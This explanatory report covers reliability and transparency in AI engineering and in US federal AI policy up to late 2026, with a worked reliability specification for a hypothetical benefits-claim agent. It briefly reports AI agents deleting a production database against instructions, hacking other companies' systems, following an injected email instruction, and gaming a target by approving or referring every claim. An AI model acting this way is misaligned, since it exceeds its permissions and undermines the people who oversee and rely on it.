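# Reliability and Transparency in US Federal AI Policy: What Reliability Engineering for AI Would Require

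## What do reliability and transparency mean for a machine?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Transparency has no equally settled definition. In US federal writing on artificial intelligence (AI), it mostly means that people can find out what a system is, how its makers tested it and how it fails. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, lists both among the qualities of a trustworthy AI system. NIST does not regulate industry, and the list is part of a voluntary framework now under revision. The choice of metrics and thresholds is left to human judgment.

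### The parts of a reliability claim

Tim Adams, an engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, divides the definition of reliability into intended function, period, conditions and probability. In *Reliability*, a handout for practitioners, he considers a reliability statement complete only when it includes all four. *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, has the same parts.

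Whether something counts as a failure depends on the machine's intended function. In a later set of slides, *What is Reliability?* (2024), Adams lists things that might be true of a copier: it is old but works, it has no colour, its glass is cracked, it will not power up, it is out of toner, or somebody else is using it. A shop that sells colour posters and an office that copies invoices could count different numbers of failures from the same service log. Somebody therefore has to write down the intended function before anyone counts failures, and Adams gives that job to the customer.

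The period can be measured in units other than clock time. For a car's starter motor, engineers count turns of the key, which they call demands. A copier's period could be measured in pages or jobs, and requests are a natural unit for an AI system that answers questions.

Conditions cover how people run the machine and what surrounds it. The entry on *Reliability* in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. If the copier's reliability figure assumes ordinary dry paper and a yearly service, a jam on damp card does not refute the figure.

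Reliability is expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so a copier with a reliability of 0.98 has a 0.02 chance of failing. Because this number comes from limited evidence, Adams also wants a statement of statistical confidence. His model sentence is much more specific than most claims about AI systems: it requires a car's catalytic converter to work without failure for 80,000 miles or eight years, in specified driving conditions and with preventive maintenance, with 0.9999 probability and 95% confidence.

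NIST's own definition leaves out probability. It comes from an international standard, which defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. An ability can be defined before anyone has measured it. But it is hard to say whether a copier that jams once in a million pages has this ability, whereas anyone can check a claimed probability of jamming by printing enough pages.

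### Failure rates and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. A rate of 0.001 per hour means an average of one failure every 1,000 hours. If the rate stays constant, its reciprocal is the mean time between failures, here 1,000 hours.

Nearly two in three machines with this mean would fail at least once within 1,000 hours, assuming a constant failure rate λ. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which for 1,000 hours is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The figure is therefore easy to misread as a guarantee of 1,000 hours without a failure.

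A customer who knows only the average life of two products cannot tell which is more likely to finish a job. Adams compares two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average, for a customer who needs 10 hours of work. Manufacturer A's product fails at the same rate whatever its age. Manufacturer B's failures cluster around the 100-hour mark, with a standard deviation of 40 hours. The chance of completing the 10 hours is 0.905 for A and 0.988 for B, so A's product is almost eight times as likely to fail on the job. On the same formulas, A's product is more likely to finish if the job lasts longer than about 121 hours.

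The failure rate of a physical product often starts high because of manufacturing defects, levels off for a long time, then rises as parts wear out. Software has no parts to wear out. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, software failures are deterministic in origin and only look random because they depend on which inputs come up in use. A tax program with a faulty rule for widowed farmers will fail on every widowed farmer's return and on no others. How often it fails depends on who files, so any software reliability figure depends heavily on the mix of requests.

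Engineers describe high reliabilities by the number of nines, so 0.999 is three nines. Adams converts each number of nines into the hours per year that a building would be without electricity. The middle column below gives the equivalent for separate uses.

| Probability of success | Expected failures in a million uses | Expected time without power in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
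| 0.99 | 10,000 | 87.6 hours |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 53 minutes |
| 0.99999 | 10 | 5 minutes |

A success rate of 99.9% is nearly perfect for one person with one question, but a service that handles a million requests a day at that rate produces 1,000 failures a day. The two right-hand columns also measure different things. The power column measures availability, which is whether a system is running at all. An online service can be up all year and still give wrong answers.

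### Language models and agents

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random draw controlled by a setting called temperature. Suppose the next word is "approve" with probability 0.7 and "refuse" with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, about three in ten identical requests will get "refuse".

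At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, can change the order of the additions inside each request. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the work, reports that one large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero, and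 that all 1,000 matched once the company kept the order of the arithmetic constant.

To measure the effect of rounding, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions through four models in batches of different sizes and recorded how far the token probabilities moved. The probabilities moved noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, where the next word was already in some doubt, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. A different word can then alter the rest of a long answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size and in the number and type of processors alone shifted one model's accuracy by up to 9%. That figure is a worst case from a small model and should not stand for the large commercial systems of 2026, but it shows that a test score can depend partly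 on the hardware.

One good answer from a model is weak evidence that the next will be good, so testers have to repeat the same request and count the good answers. Repeatability alone does not make a model reliable, since a model could give the same wrong dose of a medicine every time.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. It can fail by taking a wrong action as well as by writing something wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore treats the deployed system as the model together with its data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. A failure can start in any of these parts.

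### Capability, robustness, security and safety

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and most published AI scores measure it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Imagine a customer-service agent that fails every refund request and handles everything else, and a rival that fails a random tenth of all requests. If refunds make up a tenth of the traffic, both score 90%. The manager of the refund-failing agent can send refunds to a clerk and trust the rest. The rival's manager has to check everything. (Their own measure splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.)

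Robustness is the ability to keep up performance when circumstances vary. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that can act on "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They count this as unreliability, while NIST defines robustness separately from reliability. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because failing on the second wording already counts against a reliability claim if its stated conditions include the ways real customers phrase things. A claim whose conditions cover only the first wording may be true but of little use.

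Security involves an opponent who tries to make the system fail. An email assistant might summarise ordinary messages correctly for years and still forward private files when an attacker hides an instruction to do so in an incoming message. A failure probability estimated from ordinary use doesn't predict how often the assistant will fail under attack, because an attacker who finds the one message in a million that causes a failure will choose to send it.

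Adams distinguishes reliability, which concerns the causes and likelihood of failure, from safety, which concerns failures that create hazards. A copier that jams every morning is unreliable but hurts nobody, while one that never misses a page but has an exposed hot roller is reliable but unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live store of a company's records, despite instructions forbidding it.

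Counting failures without considering their severity can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system fails once in 10 uses and each failure costs $1, while another fails once in 100,000 uses and each failure costs $1 million. The second fails far less often, but its expected loss per use is $10, compared with 10 cents for the first. Rabanser and colleagues similarly exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

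### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. A copier specified at 30 black-and-white pages a minute passes verification if it prints 30. In a shop that needs color posters, the same copier fails validation even though every part works as designed. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a software supplier verifies an AI system against the client's specification, and a buyer validates that the system meets the needs of the business. Testing is narrower than either and means measuring some characteristic with a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Evaluation includes all three.

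Verification and validation both get harder with AI. Some requirements, such as "be helpful", are hard to turn into anything testable. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a smaller program meets its requirements, but NIST considers formal verification of large models "not generally achievable" and expects many findings to be probabilistic. Validation requires knowing how a system will be used, and with a general-purpose model that knowledge is split among several parties. Developers seldom see what resellers and customers do with their models, and customers know the job but lack the developer's technical insight. Even when a developer's test results are sound, a hospital or a tax office may still need to do its own validation.

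Even the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are unsettled. In August 2026 the agency published a draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and its first request was for comments on these definitions. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

### Two senses of transparency

People who ask for a transparent AI system may want either of two things. One is disclosure, where the developer or operator provides information about what the system is, what data went into it, what it is for, how it performed in tests and how it has failed. NIST uses "transparency" in this sense and measures it by how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. NIST has also drafted a standard for public documentation of models and datasets that lists fields developers should or could fill in.

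Transparency can also mean understanding which of a model's internal calculations led to a given output. Researchers usually call this interpretability. NIST's framework instead uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" for what an output means given the system's purpose.

Disclosing information about a model is separate from understanding its internal calculations, and either can happen without the other. A company could publish every test result for a model whose calculations nobody can follow, and a laboratory could trace some of a model's calculations in detail while keeping its failure records private. NIST says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or secure.

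An outsider needs disclosure first to check a claimed failure rate. A buyer can count a copier's misfeeds without looking inside the machine, provided that the seller shares the service log and defines a misfeed. Interpretability would be most valuable where counting doesn't work, for instance when a failure is too rare for any practical test to find. Large models are still hard to interpret, and NIST lists the difficulty of tracing individual outputs among the limits on evaluation.

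## What has US federal policy said AI systems must be?

Since 2019, presidents of both parties, Congress and NIST have called for reliable or trustworthy AI systems, but none of them has specified how reliable the systems must be. Their instructions mostly bind federal agencies, and most of what they ask of the companies that build AI is voluntary.

Many of these instructions are executive orders, which are written instructions from a president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow them, but private companies need not unless the order uses a power that Congress has already granted. A later president can revoke an order with a signature. Most orders also include a standard clause saying they create no right enforceable in court, so a veteran whose benefits claim goes wrong because of an agency's unreliable software could not sue under an order about reliable AI.

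### Reliability as a general quality, 2019 to 2023

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2019. The order dealt mainly with research, data and training, but it also gave NIST 180 days to plan federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. It did not define those three adjectives, and it placed no new duties on companies selling AI products. NIST published its plan that August and included metrics and performance testing among the areas where it wanted standards.

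The next order went further, though only for the government's own use of AI. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to make sure that their use of AI was "accurate, reliable, and effective" and consistent with the uses for which the system was trained. For example, an agency with software trained on clear passport photographs would have had to reconsider before running it on blurred camera footage. This requirement is an early, loose version of the conditions that engineers state when they claim a system is reliable.

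The 2020 order covered both senses of transparency. Agencies had to disclose relevant information about their AI to Congress and the public where practicable, and compile a yearly inventory of their uses of it. They also had to make the AI's operations and results understandable enough for experts and users. An agency whose existing software fell short had to draw up a plan to fix or retire it. But each agency judged its own software, and the order set no threshold for compliance, so two agencies could run the same program, see it misread one form in fifty, and disagree about whether it was reliable. The order did not apply to defence and national security systems.

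A few weeks later, on 1 January 2021, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of the annual defence bill. It gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and required it to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including transparency, robustness, verification and validation. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, and this one has outlasted two changes of president. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's hearing charter *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) still described plans to reauthorise it.

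NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and put "valid and reliable" at the base of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Another characteristic, "accountable and transparent", relates to all the others. Validity and reliability are the base because the other characteristics cannot make up for their absence. Wrong tax advice from a chatbot is not useful, even if the chatbot protects people's privacy and treats every customer alike. Organisations that follow the framework should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and document how far their findings hold outside the conditions in which they developed it.

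NIST has a good reason for leaving the thresholds to each organisation, because an error rate of one in ten is acceptable for a music service's recommendations but not for a hospital's doses. The framework's users should set and document their own risk tolerance, but companies face no penalty for skipping that step.

### The 2023 order and the 2025 plan

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), came closer to placing a duty on developers. It called for testing and monitoring to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended". It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require information from industry, to make companies training the largest models tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans and how they protected the models against theft. These companies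 also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

The reporting requirement started at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, a threshold that measures how much computation went into a model, not how reliable the model is. Companies had to report their red-team findings to the government, but not to the public, and no finding obliged them to delay a release. Even the strictest federal order therefore required companies to disclose information about dangerous capabilities, but not to prove that their models were reliable.

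Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025).

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says more about reliability than the change of policy might suggest. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, holds a copy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It says this makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and advanced AI therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack), led by the Defense Advanced Research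 Projects Agency, which funds research for the military.

America's AI Action Plan also describes evaluations as how the industry assesses "the performance and reliability of AI systems", and suggests that regulators explore using them when they apply existing law. To build what the plan calls an evaluations ecosystem, NIST would publish guidelines for agencies that want to test AI for their own missions. Agencies and researchers would meet at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would fund testbeds where researchers could try out systems for farming, transport or healthcare in secure, realistic settings.

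A measurement scientist would want most of this, but every item is a recommendation to an agency, and a developer who ignored the plan would not break any rule. The plan also calls for a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry and fewer regulations that impede it. It recommends better measurement but does not make it a condition of deployment.

The plan's one specific recommendation for NIST's framework was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It proposed no changes to the framework's treatment of reliability or transparency.

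In June 2025 the Department of Commerce narrowed the role of NIST's AI Safety Institute, which had been set up under Biden, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Its evaluations were to focus on capabilities that might threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Action Plan added evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

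CAISI cannot require developers to give it access to their models, so it relies on agreements. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every developer of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In March 2026, CAISI reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. A buyer has more leverage than a testing centre alone because it can refuse to buy. In May, CAISI made testing agreements with developers.

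### Cyber capability as the threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending computer networks, but one section covers the release of new models. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

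The same officials had to design a voluntary arrangement for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The wider public may get the model later still. Earlier drafts had 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

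The arrangement does not let officials delay a release. The order expressly states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. According to the Congressional Research Service, coverage may have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

A classified cyber benchmark also measures something different from a reliability test. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in nine attempts out of ten. It would be a strong candidate for coverage under the order, but officials would still not know how often it deletes the wrong file while doing a small firm's accounts. A weaker model that deleted files every day would never come to their attention. The order addresses what an attacker could do with a model, so a model that attacks more reliably is a greater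 concern under it.

NIST has a smaller part in this scheme than in earlier ones. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult NIST, among others. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". There may be good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a cyber test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it, but customers cannot use classified scores to compare products.

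Three days later, Trump did address reliability in a related document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. He instructed the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. These are largely the agencies that the 2020 order left out. The instruction binds them, but the quoted passage sets no level of reliability, and it requires only that the AI be designed to be reliable, which is weaker than requiring that its reliability be demonstrated.

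Even with voluntary arrangements in place, the administration has acted against a particular model because of the model's power. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The signing followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies'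 systems.

The Accord's wording comes closer to an engineer's idea of reliability than that of the June order. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have controls "to ensure that their technology behaves as intended" and should promptly find and resolve any problems. The signers committed themselves to four layers:

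1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers want) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any faults.
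3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The signers also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

"Behaves as intended" resembles the first part of a reliability claim, the intended function, but omits the time period, conditions and probability that such a claim also needs. The Accord also does not specify who writes down what a company intends. If the company writes it down after the fact, it can describe almost any behaviour as intended.

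The auditor's task has a similar weakness. Under the third layer, the auditor examines whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether the model does. If a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to enter systems without permission, an auditor who finds that it catches 60% can truthfully report that it works as intended, even though it misses 40% of attempts. Auditing the controls is still useful, since a company may believe that its monitor catches 60% when it catches 20%. But the public would need to know the company's target to learn much about the model from the audit.

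Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. The Accord also lacks detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two signers could therefore hire different auditors, use different tests and both announce that they passed.

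Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the same day. It requires agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, reports and policy documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

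For now, the new term covers exactly what the old one did. The 2020 Act's definition, in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence in federal usage. The order may make rules harder to follow, though it does not change how reliable any system is. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and company compliance programmes.

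### Dates for the Accord

The Accord had no firm deadlines when the companies signed it. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. On 3 December, members of this task force met representatives of the signatories to discuss carrying out the Accord. SpaceX, xAI's owner, attended in xAI's place.

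The White House then posted a statement on X. A Reuters report on CNA (2026) quotes parts of it, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) gives further details. The companies agreed to two dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for internal technical controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security |
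| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Some reports made these commitments sound firmer than they are. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) described firm deadlines and steps companies "must" take, but the wording Reuters quotes is that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet. A company that misses either date faces no legal penalty under the Accord.

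The December items are also mostly preparations. A company can meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor and publishing a timetable, without yet having the controls in place. An auditor who starts work on 31 December may have to wait another month for the minimum standards. The signatories stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so the companies under audit will have a large say in how auditors judge them.

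Dates make the Accord easier to check. Before December, a company could always say its plans were under way, but from January 2027 anyone can ask it to name its auditor.

### What lasted and what narrowed

Administrations of both parties have consistently wanted AI systems to be tested before deployment and to do what their makers intend. They have mostly relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. NIST's framework, written under a law passed in Trump's first term and published under Biden, is still the most detailed federal account of what makes an AI system trustworthy.

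The larger change is in what the testers look for and who learns the results.

| Text | Who does the checking | What they check | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Each civilian agency | Its own AI, against nine principles | Congress and the public, where practicable |
| NIST framework (2023) | Any organisation that chooses to | Seven characteristics, with reliability at the base | Whomever the organisation chooses |
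| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers of the largest models | Harmful capabilities, through red-team tests | The Department of Commerce |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | The NSA and partner agencies | Cyber capabilities | The government, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The Accord (2026) | Company teams and hired auditors | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board |

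The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. That is broadly right, though the shift began before Trump's return. Biden's reporting duty already concentrated on models that might help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Trump removed the wider programme around it, which also dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. The narrower concern with dangerous capabilities remained in 2026, with the NSA now leading.

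One argument for this narrowing is that a model that helps an attacker shut down a power grid could do more harm in a day than thousands of chatbots giving poor advice. The government also knows things about such attacks that no company does. Ordinary failures are easier to notice, and customers can complain or take their business elsewhere. But some failures stay hidden even from the people they harm. If a faulty program wrongly marks someone as a bad tenant, for example, that person may never find out why no landlord calls back.

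The Accord slightly reverses the narrowing. Its signers promise to prevent agents from breaking into another company's computers when their operators wanted something else. An agent that does this has failed at its job, whatever the break-in shows about its skill, so the promise concerns how a system behaves in use. But it covers only the most capable models and concentrates on the gravest failures, so it will be little help to a benefits office that wants to know how often a model misreads a form.

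### No numerical target

None of these federal orders, frameworks and agreements contains a public numerical target for reliability. They do contain other numbers, such as 10^26 training operations in Biden's order, 30 days of access in Executive Order 14409, and now two dates in the Accord. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model may well be a number too, but it is classified and measures cyber capability.

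The Accord's most concrete promise, as signed, is that models do not access systems in unintended ways. It allows no exceptions, and an auditor could not confirm it because no finite number of tests can show that a failure rate is exactly zero. A reliability target for this promise might instead require that, in ordinary office work, the agent enter a system without permission in fewer than one of every 100,000 tasks, shown with 95% confidence. The figures are invented, but an auditor could check each part of the target.

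A single reliability target for all of AI would make no sense, for the same reason that NIST leaves tolerances to each organisation. Federal officials could instead require every developer or agency to choose a target for each important use, publish it and report results against it. The 2020 order came closest with its inventories and its plans to fix or retire faulty software, but it did not require agencies to state a failure rate. A failure rate could next appear in the minimum internal standards that the companies are writing for themselves, which are due by 31 January 2027.

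## What has to be specified before reliability can be measured?

An auditor cannot check whether an AI system "behaves as intended", as the Accord puts it, until someone has written down five things: the intended function, what counts as a failure and how severe each kind is, the operating conditions, the unit of exposure (a request, a task or an hour of use), and the reliability target. Policymakers often skip this step. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that policy debates turn to ethics before anyone has asked whether a given system works.

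Pan and colleagues adapt reliability engineering to AI, and tie every reliability claim to a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the operating conditions) and evidence. They advise engineers to write a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy, and fill one in for self-driving cars on California roads. It has rows for function, conditions, failures, metrics, testing, monitoring and limits, but none for a target, so a reader can tell from it whether failures are becoming rarer but not whether they are rare enough.

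### A specification for a benefits agent

Suppose a federal agency pays a monthly benefit to people too ill to work, and wants an AI agent to help decide claims. The agent recommends a decision and a human examiner signs it. The agency and its figures are hypothetical.

| Part | What the agency writes down |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Read the claim file, look up the applicant's earnings, apply the eligibility rules in force on the filing date, and recommend approval, denial or referral to a senior examiner, citing a page for each finding. Send no letters, change no records, open no other files. |
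| Failures | Any departure from this function, in four severity classes |
| Operating conditions | First claims by adults, in English or Spanish, up to 300 typed or scanned pages; one fixed version of the model, its instructions and its tools; examiners who sign at most 25 decisions a day |
| Unit of exposure | One claim with a signed decision |
| Target | Fewer than one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims |

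A system's intended function has to be narrow enough to test. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the intended function of agentic AI as reasoning, planning, adapting and safely pursuing goals. That is a fair description of the technology, but it is too broad to count failures against. The benefits agent's function can be tested, because two examiners can open the cited page and check whether it supports the finding.

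The function also includes what the agent must not do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions as if it were an untrusted account. So the agency would instruct the agent not to send letters and also block its access to the mailing system, because an agent can ignore an instruction.

Failures range from trivial to ruinous, and the agency sorts them by consequence.

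| Severity | Example | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A clumsy sentence in the summary | Logs it |
| Marginal | A wrong page number that costs the examiner ten minutes | Reviews a sample every month |
| Critical | A wrong recommendation to deny, which the examiner catches, or a payment to someone ineligible | Investigates each case |
| Catastrophic | A wrongful denial: an eligible person is refused the benefit | Stops using the agent on similar claims and reopens past ones |

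The four classes come from a US military safety standard, which *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted for AI agents. In that version, a materially incorrect result is "critical", and only a failure that compromises the whole process is "catastrophic". A single wrongful denial would therefore be in the second most severe class. The benefits agency puts it in the most severe class because the applicant may lose the rent money even if the rest of the process is running well.

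Some cases are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. For example, the agent might recommend denying an applicant who does earn too much, but cite somebody else's hospital record. The denial would be correct, but the applicant would waste an appeal on the wrong point. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person.

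The agency also needs a way to recognise a wrongful denial. Counting successful appeals would be easiest, but it would miss everyone who gives up. A better method is to have experienced examiners decide a random sample of denied claims again, without seeing what the agent recommended.

These operating conditions exclude 400-page files and appeals, so the reliability figure does not apply to them. The conditions include the examiners' workload because an examiner with 60 files to sign will catch fewer mistakes than one with 25. Pan and colleagues would also have the agency retest the affected parts whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes, because the old results are for a different system.

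### Exposure and the target

A count of failures means little unless we also know how much the system was used. In the California data, which run from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo's test cars left self-driving mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars drove much further. Pan and colleagues calculate 0.083 such events per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, so Waymo's rate was about a seventh of Zoox's.

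The choice of unit can also make a system look more reliable. If the benefits agent makes 50 tool calls per claim, one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims is also one in 500,000 tool calls. A vendor would probably prefer to advertise the second figure, but the first is more relevant to applicants. Even the per-claim rate can understate the risk to eligible applicants. If only 4,000 of every 10,000 applicants are eligible, one wrongful denial in 10,000 claims means that one in 4,000 eligible applicants is wrongly denied.

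An agency that decides two million claims a year could make almost 200 wrongful denials and still meet the target. Somebody in authority has to accept that number, or pay for a lower one. (How many claims the agency would have to check before it could believe the figure is a separate, statistical question.)

A target for wrongful denials alone would also be easy to game. An agent could meet it by recommending approval of every claim or by referring every claim to a senior examiner. The agency therefore needs other limits too, such as fewer than one wrongful approval in 200 claims and no more than 15% of claims referred.

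### Finding hazards before testing

Testers find it hard to count failures nobody has thought of, so engineers look for hazards before they test. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists how each part of a system could fail, why, with what effect, and how anyone would notice. Three rows of an FMEA table for the benefits agent might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
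|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips a page of medical evidence | The scan is too faint for the software to read | An eligible applicant looks healthy | The agent has read fewer pages than the file contains | Refer every file with an unread page |
| The agent applies an old income limit | Congress raised the limit, but the agent's rulebook is out of date | The agent recommends denying everyone who earns between the two limits | Wrong answers on practice claims just above the old limit | Rerun the practice claims after every rule change |
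| The agent uses another person's earnings | The database returns someone with the same name | The applicant seems to earn too much | The identity numbers differ | Reject any record whose number does not match |

Analysts traditionally rank the rows by severity, likelihood and how hard the failure is to detect. The outdated income limit may deserve attention first, even if Congress seldom changes the limit, because a single missed update would affect thousands of people.

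Published lists of failures can help an analyst start a table. Pan and colleagues give twelve failure modes for AI systems, with causes, warning signs and controls. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agents' failures into reasoning, control flow (such as stopping at the wrong point) and action. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A list built this way will best cover the failures that programmers notice, which are unlikely to include an outdated income limit.

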